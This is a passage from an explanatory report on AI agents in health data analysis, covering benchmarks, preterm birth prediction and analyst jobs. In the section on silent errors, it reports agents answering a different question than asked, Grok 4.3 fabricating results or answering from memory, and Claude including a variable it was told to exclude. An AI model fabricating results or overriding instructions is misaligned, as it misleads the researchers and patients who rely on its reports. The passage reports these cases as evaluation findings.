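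OpenAI's own benchmark, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), requires more statistical judgment. Li and Ho built its genetics and medicine problems from simulated data, so they know the right answers. According to Koch and colleagues, the 129 problems give agents little guidance, use data that may contain errors, and require 3 to 13 connected decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports that the company's strongest model at the time had a pass rate of 28.7%, or 31.5% in a more powerful mode.

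Agents do much better on short, well-defined problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% on CompBioBench, a set of 100 separate problems from Genentech and Roche, according to *Anthropic's Claude Surpasses PhD Experts in Bioinformatics with BioMysteryBench* (2026), a summary on a personal website.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Best reported result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompBioBench | 100 separate problems, 11 to 18 minutes each on average | 81% correct | Claude Opus 4.6 |
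| OmicsBench | 97 analyses, one request at a time | 0.57 out of 1, or 0.67 with retries | Claude Opus 5 |
| BixBench3 | 20 studies from raw data, with methods specified | 48% of results reproduced | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GeneBench-Pro | 129 problems with little guidance | 28.7% passed, or 31.5% in Pro mode | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The scores are not directly comparable, because OmicsBench gives partial credit and the benchmarks didn't all test the same models. Still, the gap in scores between short and long problems is large. None of these scores shows how accurately a current model would predict preterm birth, which also depends on how much information about it the bacterial data contain.

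### When working code gives the wrong answer

A silent error is a mistake that produces a believable result instead of an error message. Wang and colleagues found that most of the incorrect programs in their study still ran. Letting the LLMs correct themselves fixed many problems with missing columns and misused packages, but some of the repaired programs then ran and gave wrong answers, which can be harder to notice than crashes.

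The agents in the study by Shaked and Nagisetty often answered a slightly different question from the one in the prompt. Some returned a fixed number of top genes for each group when the task called for only the genes that met a certain standard. Others tested a list of genes they had written themselves instead of the whole dataset. A biologist who received such a list would see real gene names and reasonable statistics. Grok 4.3 made up results or wrote answers from memory more often than the other models.

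Similar problems occur with images. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 16 tasks from published biology studies, such as counting cells or tracking them over time. Agents handled routine two-dimensional images well, but on some tasks with 3D images or video, none scored above 0.19 out of 1. Agents built for biology, including Biomni, did not close that gap. Scores also varied more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. Neither the time an agent spent nor a separate AI review of its methods distinguished correct runs from wrong ones.

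The most detailed evidence on medical records comes from *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study by researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital. They used public data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 nine times in each of three modes. In the first, it only proposed research questions; in the second, it wrote and carried out its own statistical plan; and in the third, it followed a plan from the researchers. They checked its work against a published analysis of the same data.

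When Claude wrote its own plan, it chose suitable statistical methods every time. But in all six runs in the two less autonomous modes, it left out 184 eyes that belonged in one part of the analysis, because one comparison in the code excluded values exactly at the cutoff. If a rule should include patients who are 40 or older, for example, writing "over 40" drops everyone who is exactly 40. The omission hardly changed the estimated median time to reach good vision, so no one could have told from the result that eyes were missing. Repeating the analysis wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, because Claude made it in all six runs.

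Following the researchers' plan fixed that problem in nearly every run, but other problems remained. The researchers had instructed Claude to leave the number of eye injections out of one calculation and explained why, but Claude included it anyway in several runs. In the published analysis, being able to read five more letters on an eye chart at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. In four of the eight runs that finished, the increase was only 22% to 26%.

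Another mistake made a model look better than it was. Claude divided the patients' follow-up time into too many pieces, producing 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance is similar to AUROC and measures how well a model ranks patients by when something happens to them. The researchers could not have detected the problem from the output alone. In the same run, Claude got the direction of another result wrong, reporting that patients with better starting vision had good vision for a shorter time. It called this finding a paradox.

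The researchers rated eight of 17 written summaries fully satisfactory and found that two contained errors that could mislead doctors. The study tested one model on one dataset, so these rates may not apply elsewhere. But mistakes about which patients to include and what to adjust for can occur in any study of patient records, and someone has to read the code to find them.

### Comparing AI with people

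The eye study also found problems in the human analysis it used as a reference. The original code did not account for some eyes belonging to the same patient, and some of the data violated an assumption of the statistical method. Claude repeated both problems when it worked without guidance. When the researchers asked it to check for problems and fix them, it carried out one of the standard checks in 17 of 18 runs.

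This supports a point that Ian McCulloh, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made to Live Science. He said people tend to assume that AI makes many errors while playing down their own. One of his clients complained that an AI missed 15% of cases, without realizing that his employees missed 25%. McCulloh said the goal is "to do better than people", not to be perfect.

Comparing error rates is sensible if the comparison includes false alarms as well as misses. A tool that flagged every patient as high-risk would miss nobody but be useless. It also matters whether analysts repeat each other's errors, since ten analysts using the same agent might all leave out the same 184 eyes.

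Long analyses often have no human error rate for comparison. Koch and colleagues measured agents against published results, not against people attempting the same tasks. A second team of scientists would probably not reproduce every result either, so an agent's 48% could be closer to human performance than it looks. Ma and Ji's Kaggle rankings are more useful for comparing LLMs with people because both made predictions for the same data.

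Ethan Goh, a physician and researcher at Stanford, told Live Science that health care has no standard benchmarks for AI. He said that benchmarks are expensive to produce and that the few existing ones soon become outdated because commercial models improve so quickly. His group planned to develop standards by the end of 2026.

Bioinformatics has many tests for AI but too few agreed standards. Shaked and Nagisetty list nearly 30 earlier benchmarks, some of which have had mistakes. According to *Speak to a Protein*, leading models scored only about 17% on open-answer questions in the original BixBench, partly because some questions were ambiguous and some official answers were wrong. Experts later corrected a set of 50 questions. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026), a review of such tests, recommends checking both the final answer and the steps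 that led to it. It also recommends that researchers state which claims their scores cannot support.

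## Would faster analysis bring medical discoveries sooner?

Faster analysis alone would probably bring discoveries about preterm birth only slightly sooner. AI sped up coding, which takes far less time than collecting data or running trials. The AI-written models in the 2026 study also predicted preterm birth too poorly to help patients. Faster analysis seems more likely to speed up discovery in research that reuses shared data, because other people have already done the slow work of collecting it.

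### From data to a usable test

Researchers have to complete six steps before doctors can rely on a new test for preterm birth:

1. Recruit pregnant women, collect samples or scans, and wait for the births.
2. Measure the samples in a laboratory.
3. Pool the results with those of other studies, if one study is too small.
4. Build a prediction model.
5. Test the finished model on new patients.
6. Show that babies do better when doctors act on the result.

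The LLMs sped up model building, the fourth step, by writing in minutes what a programmer would write in hours or days.

Pregnancy limits how fast researchers can collect data. A woman who gives blood at 20 weeks may not deliver for another 20, and about nine in ten women will deliver at term. To observe 400 preterm births, researchers need to follow about 4,000 pregnancies. They can save time by using old medical records, but those records took years to accumulate too.

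Pooling data can be just as slow. *Prognostic value of cervical length for spontaneous preterm birth in asymptomatic women* (2026) combined individual patients' records from studies that had measured the cervix by ultrasound. The researchers first searched for studies in September 2020 and published their results in June 2026. They obtained records for 91,404 women in 27 studies, but could not get data for about half of the eligible women. An LLM might help convert such records to a common format, but it can't make other research groups share them.

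Many researchers never test their models on new patients. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of models that predict preterm birth, stillbirth or unusually small babies. Only 11 of the studies tested a model on a separate group of patients, and seven of those 11 used patients from a different time period. Testing a model on future patients takes even longer. In March 2026, the Danish hospital Rigshospitalet began a study of 2,000 women to find out whether an existing AI model for ultrasound images performs differently when the scanner's settings change. The study, *The Impact of Image Acquisition in Cervical Ultrasound on AI-Based Prediction*, is registered as observational, so it will not show whether using the model improves care.

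Answering that last question requires a trial. According to *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes* (2026), nobody has rigorously compared an AI model for assessing pregnancy risk with standard care in a randomized trial. Researchers have done this for PreTRM, a simpler blood test, in the PRIME trial. A replication study, *Clinical Validation of a Proteomic Biomarker Threshold for Increased Risk*, came out in 2021, followed by the trial's first results in January 2025 and its full report in January 2026.

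If AI had saved two weeks of coding during those five years, the whole process would have been less than 1% shorter. The saving could be larger in a project where researchers try many models before finding one worth testing, but they would still have to wait for new patients to give birth.

### What a better score means for patients

A model's AUROC doesn't directly show how many preterm births it would catch. To work that out, we need to know how common preterm birth is, where doctors set the cutoff for high risk, and how the risk scores are distributed.

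Take 1,000 pregnancies, 100 of which will end preterm. Assume that the scores follow a bell curve in both the term and preterm groups, with the same spread, and that the preterm group's average is d standard deviations higher. Then:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.57 corresponds to a d of 0.25, so the two curves overlap almost completely. An AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to a d of 0.66.

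Now set the cutoff so that it wrongly flags 10% of the women who will deliver at term. That is 90 of 900 women, and it puts the cutoff 1.28 standard deviations above the term group's average. The share of preterm births above the cutoff is:

share found = Φ(d − 1.28)

| AUROC | Example | Preterm births found | Preterm births missed | False alarms | Chance that a flagged woman delivers preterm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
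| 0.50 | Guessing | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.57 | Best LLM-written model | 15 | 85 | 90 | 14% |
| 0.68 | Top human team | 27 | 73 | 90 | 23% |
| 0.90 | Hypothetical strong model | 70 | 30 | 90 | 44% |

The best LLM-written model would find five more preterm births than picking women at random. A woman it flagged would have a 14% chance of delivering preterm, compared with 9.5% for a woman it didn't flag. Since the average is 10%, a woman and her doctor would learn little from either result. The top human team's model would find 12 more preterm births than the LLM-written one with the same number of false alarms, but it would still miss nearly three in four.

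Doctors could find more cases by lowering the cutoff. If they accepted false alarms for 30% of term pregnancies, or 270 women, the LLM-written model would find about 39 preterm births and the human team's about 55.

These are rough estimates. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the AUROCs come from a small test set in which 41% of the women delivered preterm. A model might also rank patients differently in a general clinic, where fewer have known risk factors.

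A model's cutoff needs as much care as the model itself. Golob and colleagues found that the winning model for early preterm birth still ranked women well without the week of sample collection as an input. But at the cutoff it used, it flagged none of the women who delivered before 32 weeks.

### Is the limit the code or the data?

More advanced methods have not clearly outperformed simple ones on the same preterm birth data, which suggests that better code is not the main thing missing. Zhang and colleagues compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, in studies that had used both. For preterm birth, the best machine-learning model typically scored only 0.01 higher on AUROC, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they pooled the studies in a second analysis, the gain was 0.03, but results varied so widely between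 studies that they consider the clinical benefit uncertain.

The typical machine-learning study of preterm birth reported an AUROC of 0.73, much higher than the LLMs' 0.57, but the data were different. Zhang and colleagues included only studies that used routine clinical information, such as age, blood pressure and earlier pregnancies, and excluded those that used omics data. Some models also used information available only at birth, such as the baby's weight. The best results tended to come from models that used information from late in pregnancy, when preterm birth is easier to predict but there is less time to prevent it.

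The best-performing models typically used only about 22 pieces of information per woman. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be too little for machine learning to show an advantage, and that models using only routine records may have reached their limits.

Very large datasets alone do not solve the problem. *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction* used records of about 771,000 pregnancies, most in Sweden and the rest in Chile and Singapore. The researchers built a separate model for each country, using only information available by week 14. They trained each model on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. The models predicted whether a pregnancy would have at least one of several bad outcomes, including preterm birth, stillbirth and severe bleeding.

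| Country | Pregnancies | AUROC of current risk assessment | AUROC of AI model | Bad outcomes found when 30% of other pregnancies are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 727,354 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Chile | 5,934 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 55% |
| Singapore | 37,813 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 45% |

Sweden's dataset had more than 100 times as many pregnancies as Chile's, but the two models had the same AUROC. The countries recorded different information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size. Still, it suggests that adding more records of the same kind would not help much. The researchers also tried TabPFN, a newer AI model pretrained on millions of artificial datasets, but for the final comparison they chose LightGBM, an established method that combines many decision trees.

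The Swedish results are also consistent with the bell-curve estimates above. For an AUROC of 0.65 and false alarms in 30% of unaffected pregnancies, the formula predicts that a model will find 51% of cases, and the Swedish model found 50.4%. In 1,000 Swedish pregnancies, it would find about 52 of 104 bad outcomes and raise about 270 false alarms. The model improves on the current guidelines, which were barely better than guessing, but most of the women it flags would have none of the outcomes.

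Images contain information that ordinary records leave out. *The Combined Use of Cervical Ultrasound and Deep Learning* (Sejer, Pegios and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model trained on 7,862 ultrasound images of the cervix from 4,224 pregnancies, taken at 19 hospitals in Denmark between 2008 and 2018. The model had an AUROC of 0.75 for spontaneous preterm birth, compared with 0.67 for cervical length alone. When each method gave false alarms for 15% of term pregnancies, the model found 51% of preterm births and cervical length found 41%.

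Half the pregnancies in the Danish data ended in spontaneous preterm birth. In such a group, about 77% of the women the AI flagged would deliver preterm. If only 100 of 1,000 pregnancies ended that way, the same model would find 51 of them and raise 135 false alarms, so only 27% of flagged women would deliver preterm. Even 27% may be too high an estimate for routine screening, because doctors had probably ordered many of the scans for women with symptoms or known risk factors.

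The AI had an advantage because it used the whole image. In 70% of preterm cases, it focused on the inner lining of the lower part of the uterus, which is not included in a measurement of cervical length. So better analysis can help when doctors have been using only a small part of the available information. *The Cervix in Context* similarly reports that machine learning has beaten cervical length in many studies of past patients, but doctors still rely on a length cutoff that catches only about 40% of spontaneous preterm births.

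Other attempts with images have been less successful. In *Perinatal artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2025), University of Kentucky researchers found that AI could use ultrasound images to estimate the time until delivery, but could detect preterm deliveries only "with limited sensitivity". For spontaneous preterm births, its estimates were off by an average of 20 days.

A third large study came out on December 3, 2026. *Could AI be used to predict pregnancy complications?* (McCormick, 2026) describes how a team from MIT and the health care provider Kaiser Permanente used ten years of records from over 400,000 pregnancies to predict seven complications, including preterm birth, then tested its models on a smaller public dataset called All of Us. The team had first reviewed more than 800 papers and found that many earlier models needed specialized data or worked poorly on different kinds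 of patients. Cassandra Parent, the first author, said that predictions of gestational diabetes, preeclampsia and high blood pressure in pregnancy, in contrast to predictions of birth outcomes, could already have a clinical impact at reasonable cost.

The microbiome contest is the best evidence that modeling skill still matters. All the teams had the same data, but the top team scored 0.68 on preterm birth and the median team 0.58. Golob and colleagues combined the predictions of several leading models and reached 0.74. In the screening example, this would raise the number of preterm births found from 27 to about 36. AI could make it easier to try many approaches and combine the best of them. But the test set was small, and the organizers chose the models to combine after seeing how well each had done on it, so the 0.74 may be too high.

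Combining different kinds of data may help more. Sarwal and colleagues give the example of RSClin, a tool for early breast cancer that combines the activity of 21 genes with ordinary clinical information. It predicts better than either source alone whether the cancer will return and how much treatment would help. Doing the same for preterm birth would require studies that collect both kinds of data from the same women. Researchers may also need to know more about the biology. UCSF's *Why Autoantibodies May Be Linked to Preterm Birth Risk in Some Women* (October 2026) still described doctors as struggling to understand why preterm birth happens.

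### What doctors can do for a woman at high risk

A prediction helps a patient only if it leads to better care. Vaginal progesterone works for women with a short cervix, but they account for only about 2% of pregnancies and 6% of spontaneous preterm births, according to *Clinical Validation of a Proteomic Biomarker Threshold*. Women who have already had a spontaneous preterm birth account for another 4% of pregnancies and 11% of spontaneous preterm births. That leaves more than 80% of spontaneous preterm births among women with neither warning sign.

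*Neonatal Outcomes after Maternal Biomarker-Guided Preterm Birth Intervention* lists two other options, low-dose aspirin and closer contact with nurses or doctors. If an early birth seems likely, doctors can also give corticosteroids to help the baby mature and, before 32 weeks, magnesium sulfate to reduce the risk of cerebral palsy. These drugs can make preterm birth less harmful, but they don't prevent it. Better newborn care and corticosteroids account for most of the improvement in survival over recent decades.

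PRIME, reported in *Neonatal impact of maternal biomarker screening for risk of preterm birth* (Iriye, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), tested whether screening and treatment together could help women with no obvious risk factors. The women had blood tests at 18 to 20 weeks of pregnancy and were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one group, women with a high-risk result received daily vaginal progesterone, low-dose aspirin and weekly calls from a nurse. In the other, nobody learned the results and all the women had routine care.

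The trial enrolled 5,018 women at 19 US sites. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *PreTRM blood test paired with targeted interventions improves neonatal outcomes* (2026), the odds of serious illness or death among newborns were 20% lower in the screened group (95% confidence interval, 4% to 34% lower). Babies in that group also spent about 5% less time in the hospital. The investigators estimated that doctors would need to screen about 39 women to prevent one admission to neonatal intensive care.

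These results are encouraging, but they have limits. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine's *Large Study Finds Maternal Biomarker Test Reduces Neonatal Morbidities and Improves Outcomes* says that the test's maker, Sera Prognostics, sponsored the trial. The investigators stopped recruiting early because the results looked good, and stopping for this reason tends to exaggerate a treatment's benefit. The women in the screened group knew their test results. The trial tested the treatments as a package and had no group in which everyone received them, so it can't show which treatment helped or whether the blood test was needed to choose the patients.

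In *Progress in reducing the burden of preterm birth*, an editorial published with the trial, Ecker (2026) calls the results hopeful but "not the final answer". He notes that researchers have tested many promising remedies that did not work, and that trials take so long partly because it is hard to identify the women at risk. Better prediction could therefore speed up the search for treatments, but researchers would still have to find ones that work.

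The PreTRM test uses the ratio of two proteins in the blood, so the calculation is simple. The hard part was finding proteins that predict preterm birth, confirming the result in other women and running a trial with thousands of participants.

Some ways to prevent preterm birth don't require a prediction model. *Screening, Treating STIs During Pregnancy May Cut Preterm Birth Risk* (Solomon and Sohrabi, 2026) reported in November on evidence that testing pregnant women twice for three common sexually transmitted infections, and treating those infected, may lower the risk. *"Actionable" risk for preterm birth* (2026), a study of births in California, draws attention to high blood pressure, diabetes, anemia, asthma and mental health conditions. Doctors can already treat many of these, and a woman with diabetes needs treatment whether or not a model predicts a preterm birth.

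### More papers without more discoveries

Faster analysis can also fill journals with unreliable results. The best-known example involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government interviews and examines thousands of people and makes much of the data public. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers over about a decade that used the survey to link one factor, such as a nutrient, to one health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by early October.

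These papers are easy to mass-produce because a researcher can keep the same code and change the factor or the disease. Suppose researchers tested 100 factors against 50 diseases, and no factor had a real connection with any disease. About 250 of the 5,000 comparisons would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. If the researchers published only those 250, each paper would look like a discovery.

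One safeguard is to make the standard stricter as the number of tests grows. A common method ranks all m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which:

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

A correction for false discoveries counts only the top-ranked results as significant and is designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of them. When Suchak and colleagues applied one to 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the reported links remained significant. The others may not all be false, but the evidence for them was weaker than readers would have thought.

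Suchak and colleagues also found papers that used only certain survey years or groups of people without a clear reason. A researcher who tries enough subsets will eventually find one that gives a significant result. The surge in papers coincided with the spread of LLMs, but this doesn't prove that LLMs caused it.

Suchak and colleagues urged journals to examine single-factor studies more closely and data holders to keep better track of who uses their data and for what. Later in 2025, Science reported that PLOS, Frontiers and other publishers were tightening their rules for papers based on open health data. Stricter rules can mean fewer weak papers, but they add work for honest researchers, including the newcomers whom AI is supposed to help.

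Pregnancy research has a similar problem with prediction models. About three quarters of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' review came out in 2022 or later, but their quality was no better than that of earlier studies. Their average AUROCs were slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. The review judged all 90 studies to have a high risk of bias in how they evaluated their models. It includes three papers on South Korean births with the same sample size, 402,092, which probably used the same data. Reusing a dataset is reasonable if each paper answers a new question, but it doesn't show whether a model works elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to stop "repetitive model development on different datasets" and concentrate on better methods, new predictors and proper validation.

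Most of this research predates the 2026 study, so the LLMs in that study did not cause the problem. But LLMs could make it worse, because they can write another prediction model in minutes, while peer reviewers still have to check it by hand.

### The best case for faster analysis

Researchers could help fix the problem by using the same tools to check existing models. Of the 90 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review, 79 had no test on outside patients. If researchers shared those models, a small team with AI could run many of them on an independent dataset to see which still worked. This would save others from building on results that don't hold up. The team would need suitable data, and someone would have to make sure that each dataset used the same definitions of preterm birth and the risk factors.

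Shared data also let researchers ask questions that the original studies were too small to answer. Golob and colleagues offer the merged microbiome dataset as a resource for future work, so a biologist with a new idea about vaginal bacteria could test it in days. Most of these ideas will fail, but it is useful to find that out quickly. A wider range of people might also come up with better ideas.

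Better models could also make trials smaller. Suppose a new treatment prevents a third of preterm births, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 2,150 women if 10% of untreated women delivered preterm. Enrolling only women flagged by the top human team's model in the screening example would raise that rate to 23% and reduce the trial to about 820 women, compared with about 1,440 using the best LLM-written model.

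Finding those women would require screening about 7,000 pregnancies to get 820 women with the human team's model, or nearly 14,000 to get 1,440 with the LLM's. This could be worthwhile for an expensive or risky treatment, since fewer women would have to take it, but it might be easier to enroll everyone if the treatment is cheap and safe. The estimate also assumes that the treatment works equally well in flagged women, which may not be true if preterm birth has a different cause in them.

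Faster analysis may help patients sooner with complications that doctors can already manage well. In *The inverted pyramid of care in modern-day obstetrics*, Magee and colleagues (2026) argue for organizing pregnancy care around early risk assessment, prevention and closer monitoring of the women who need it, and they expect AI to contribute. Preeclampsia is a good candidate because doctors can offer low-dose aspirin to women at high risk. Better prediction of preeclampsia could therefore change a patient's treatment without a new drug, though researchers would still need to show that the model worked in new patients.

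## Is the study a warning for people who analyze health data for a living?

The study is a fair warning to analysts who mainly write code to someone else's specification. It is weak evidence about analysts who design studies, clean records or decide whether to trust a result, because people did that work in the study. US white-collar employment has fallen since 2023, and AI may be one reason. But the figures don't count health data analysts separately, so they can't show whether these analysts are losing work.

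### Which parts of the job did the LLMs do?

ZeroHedge's warning to medical data analysts, which Awesome Capital reposted, covers several occupations. Biostatisticians design studies, such as drug trials, and interpret the results. Bioinformaticians analyze molecular data such as gene activity. Clinical data managers build and test databases, process incoming records and send queries when a value looks wrong, according to West Virginia University's *Example Career*.

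Sarwal and colleagues wanted their prompts to mirror the work of a bioinformatician who writes code to read data, build a prediction model and evaluate it. Those tasks fall in the middle of a project, and people did most of the work that comes before and after them.

| Task | Who did it in the 2026 study | What the study did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | People | Whether an LLM would choose a useful question |
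| Getting the data | People collected and shared them; LLM-written code had to download one dataset | Applying for access to confidential records |
| Cleaning and merging | People merged the source studies; LLM-written code matched measurements to patients | Missing values and conflicting records |
| Choosing the design and the score | People | Whether an LLM would set up a fair test unprompted |
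| Choosing a statistical method | LLMs | More complex models |
| Writing the code | LLMs | Fixing code after an error |
| Installing software and running the code | People | Whether an LLM could do this itself |
| Checking the work | People | Whether an LLM could find its own mistakes |
| Interpreting the result | People | Whether an LLM could explain what the result means for patients |
| Answering for the result | People, as named authors | Who should be responsible if an LLM does more of the work |

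The right-hand column lists gaps in one experiment, not limits of AI. Newer agents can already do some of these tasks.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians*, a US government career guide, lists six typical duties. Two of them, developing models and using statistical software, are close to what the LLMs did. The others include deciding what data a question requires, designing studies and explaining results to people without technical training. According to the guide, only "some" statisticians help write software code. The list doesn't show how long each duty takes, however, and an analyst who receives finished tables and a precise request could spend most of the week on the two that LLMs can do.

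### How much of an analyst's time could AI save?

The worrying argument is that coding makes up much of a junior analyst's job, so one experienced person with AI could do what several people did before. Whether that is true depends mostly on how much of the job is coding. Suppose coding takes a share s of the time for a project, and AI makes it k times faster. The project then takes this fraction of its old time:

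h = 1 − s + s/k

If AI makes coding ten times faster, the results are:

| Share of time spent coding | New time per project | Analysts needed for work that now takes ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 55% | 5.5 |
| 80% | 28% | 2.8 |

AI would let one analyst do the work of two only if coding took up more than half of the job, and the work of three only if it took up about three quarters. An analyst who spends 20% of the time coding could complete only 25% more projects, even if AI wrote the code instantly.

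Checking the code would reduce the time saved. If coding used to take half the project time, and reviewing AI-written code adds 15% of the original project time, the project would take 70% of its original time rather than 55%. An employer could skip the review, but silent errors like those in the eye study would then go unnoticed.

The savings could also grow quickly. If AI learns to clean data and check results reliably, the hours spent on those tasks become part of s, and a job that was 20% automatable could become 80% automatable without any change in its duties. Cost is unlikely to prevent this. In the BixBench3 tests, an average attempt at a long analysis cost $43, less than the $50.17 that a typical US mathematician or statistician earns in an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That comparison leaves out failed attempts and the time a person would need to check the agent's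 work.

### When would cheaper analysis create more work?

Saving time does not necessarily reduce the number of jobs. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, a US labor-market research group, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that AI "doesn't automate away jobs. It automates tasks." He thinks the effect on employment depends on whether workers move to more valuable tasks, lower costs bring in new demand, or employers keep the savings.

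Economists describe the effect of lower costs with the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1, a 1% fall in price raises the amount people want by about 1%. If the cost of an analysis falls in line with the time it takes, the total amount of work for analysts becomes:

total work = h^(1 − e)

For analysts who spend half their time coding, h is 0.55. Work for ten of them becomes work for 7.4 if e is 0.5, stays at ten if e is 1, and grows to 13.5 if e is 1.5. The optimistic argument therefore holds only if demand grows faster than costs fall.

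There is some reason to expect strong demand for data analysis. Sarwal and colleagues describe biology and medicine as having "too much data, too few experts", and researchers have never tested most published pregnancy models on patients outside the original studies. Cheaper analysis could make more of this work worth paying for.

But analysis is often a small part of a study's cost. Suppose it accounts for a tenth of the budget, and recruiting patients and collecting samples account for the rest. Making the analysis 45% cheaper then cuts the study's total cost by only 4.5%. Even with an e of 1.5, researchers would run only about 7% more studies, and there would be work for 5.9 analysts instead of ten. The optimistic argument is thus much stronger for research that reuses shared data, where analysis is most of the cost, than for research that needs new patients. Analysts on new studies might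 still keep busy if their employers asked for more analyses of each dataset.

The extra work might also go to people who aren't analysts. Adi Tarca expects smaller collaborations, which could mean that a doctor who can produce an analysis with AI doesn't hire an analyst.

Messy data offer analysts some protection. If a hospital database lists a baby's weight as 32 kilograms, someone may have to ask the hospital whether it should be 3.2. An LLM can flag the value and draft the question, but the answer may not be in any file it can read. Analysts who know how a hospital records its data are therefore better protected than those who receive cleaned data.

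Someone also has to answer for errors, but one senior statistician could do that for ten AI-assisted projects if each needed only a brief review. This responsibility keeps more people employed only if checking takes substantial time and employers, journals or regulators insist that it be done.

### What do official projections show?

Official US projections show growth in all the occupational groups that include these workers. Most of the groups are much broader than health research.

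| Official group | Period | Projected change | Jobs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 2025–35 | +34.6% | 95,400 |
| Statisticians, including biostatisticians | 2024–34 | +9% | 2,700 |
| Other biological scientists, including bioinformatics scientists | 2025–35 | +5% | 2,800 |
| All occupations | 2025–35 | +3.5% | 5.9 million |

The figures for data scientists look the most reassuring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August, lists data scientists among the ten fastest-growing occupations. FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026) ranks them third, behind nurse practitioners and solar panel installers. But the group includes people who work for banks, shops and software companies, and the bureau expects much of the growth to come from businesses adopting digital tools and AI.

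There is no separate employment projection for biostatisticians. O*NET OnLine's *West Virginia Employment Trends 15-2041.01*, a page from a US occupational database, gives figures for all statisticians. Of the 32,200 statisticians employed in 2024, about 8%, or 2,600, worked in health care and social assistance. That excludes those who worked on health in universities, government or research companies. Factors other than AI also affect statisticians' prospects. The federal government employs 17% of them, and the bureau projects that federal employment will shrink by 3.4% by 2035.

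The same O*NET page projects about 2,000 openings for statisticians a year, or 20,000 over the decade, although the occupation grows by only 2,700 jobs. Nearly seven in eight openings therefore come from people retiring or moving to other work. If employers left about one in six of those vacancies unfilled, the projected growth would disappear without any layoffs, and beginners would be affected first.

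The outlook for bioinformaticians is less encouraging than the projected 5% growth suggests. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends 19-1029.01*, which counts them with other biological scientists, shows 63,700 jobs in 2024, rising 1% to 64,500 by 2034. O*NET OnLine's newer *National Employment Trends 19-1029.04* shows the same group growing 5%, from 59,600 jobs in 2025 to 62,400 by 2035. The newer growth rate is higher because it is measured from a lower starting point, and the 2035 total is below the 2024 level. Research funding or changes in the survey estimates could explain the lower starting point as easily as AI could.

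None of these projections can settle the argument about AI, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The bureau also assumes full employment in the final year, so if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, its method would produce higher output and the same number of jobs. The bureau's economists could lower the projection for an industry where AI had an unusually large effect, but they say they have no data to estimate such differences. They write that their methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before.

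The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which came out the same day, rank occupations on a four-level scale, from low to very high, by how closely their tasks match what AI can do. They do not forecast job losses or separate tasks that AI takes over from tasks in which it helps a worker. Three of their five sources estimate what AI could do in theory, based on systems available by mid-2023, before any of the eight LLMs in the 2026 study came out. The other two draw on records of how people used Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

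All five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks. That assumption is a poor fit for health research, where a delay in one task can hold up the rest. An analyst who writes code in two minutes may still wait three months for permission to use the data.

### How many white-collar jobs are missing?

The broadest evidence of a weak job market comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. About two dozen large companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that the researchers projected white-collar employment to the present based on its growth from 2005 to 2019. On that trend, the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million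 more than the 31.9 million it has.

Part of the gap is an actual decline in white-collar employment, which has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs. That fits what a health analyst's employer might do after adopting AI, which is to keep current staff and not replace the next person who leaves.

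The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment had been on course to grow half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019, the expected total would be about 1.1 million lower and the gap only about 0.4 million. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, estimates a gap twice as large as the November report's. His estimate covers finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. He calls it an approximation and says that even a cautious version would leave 2 million jobs missing.

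Levanon's sectors leave out most hospitals and universities, so his count would not include a hospital's data analyst or a university's bioinformatician, though it probably would include an analyst at a research company that runs drug trials.

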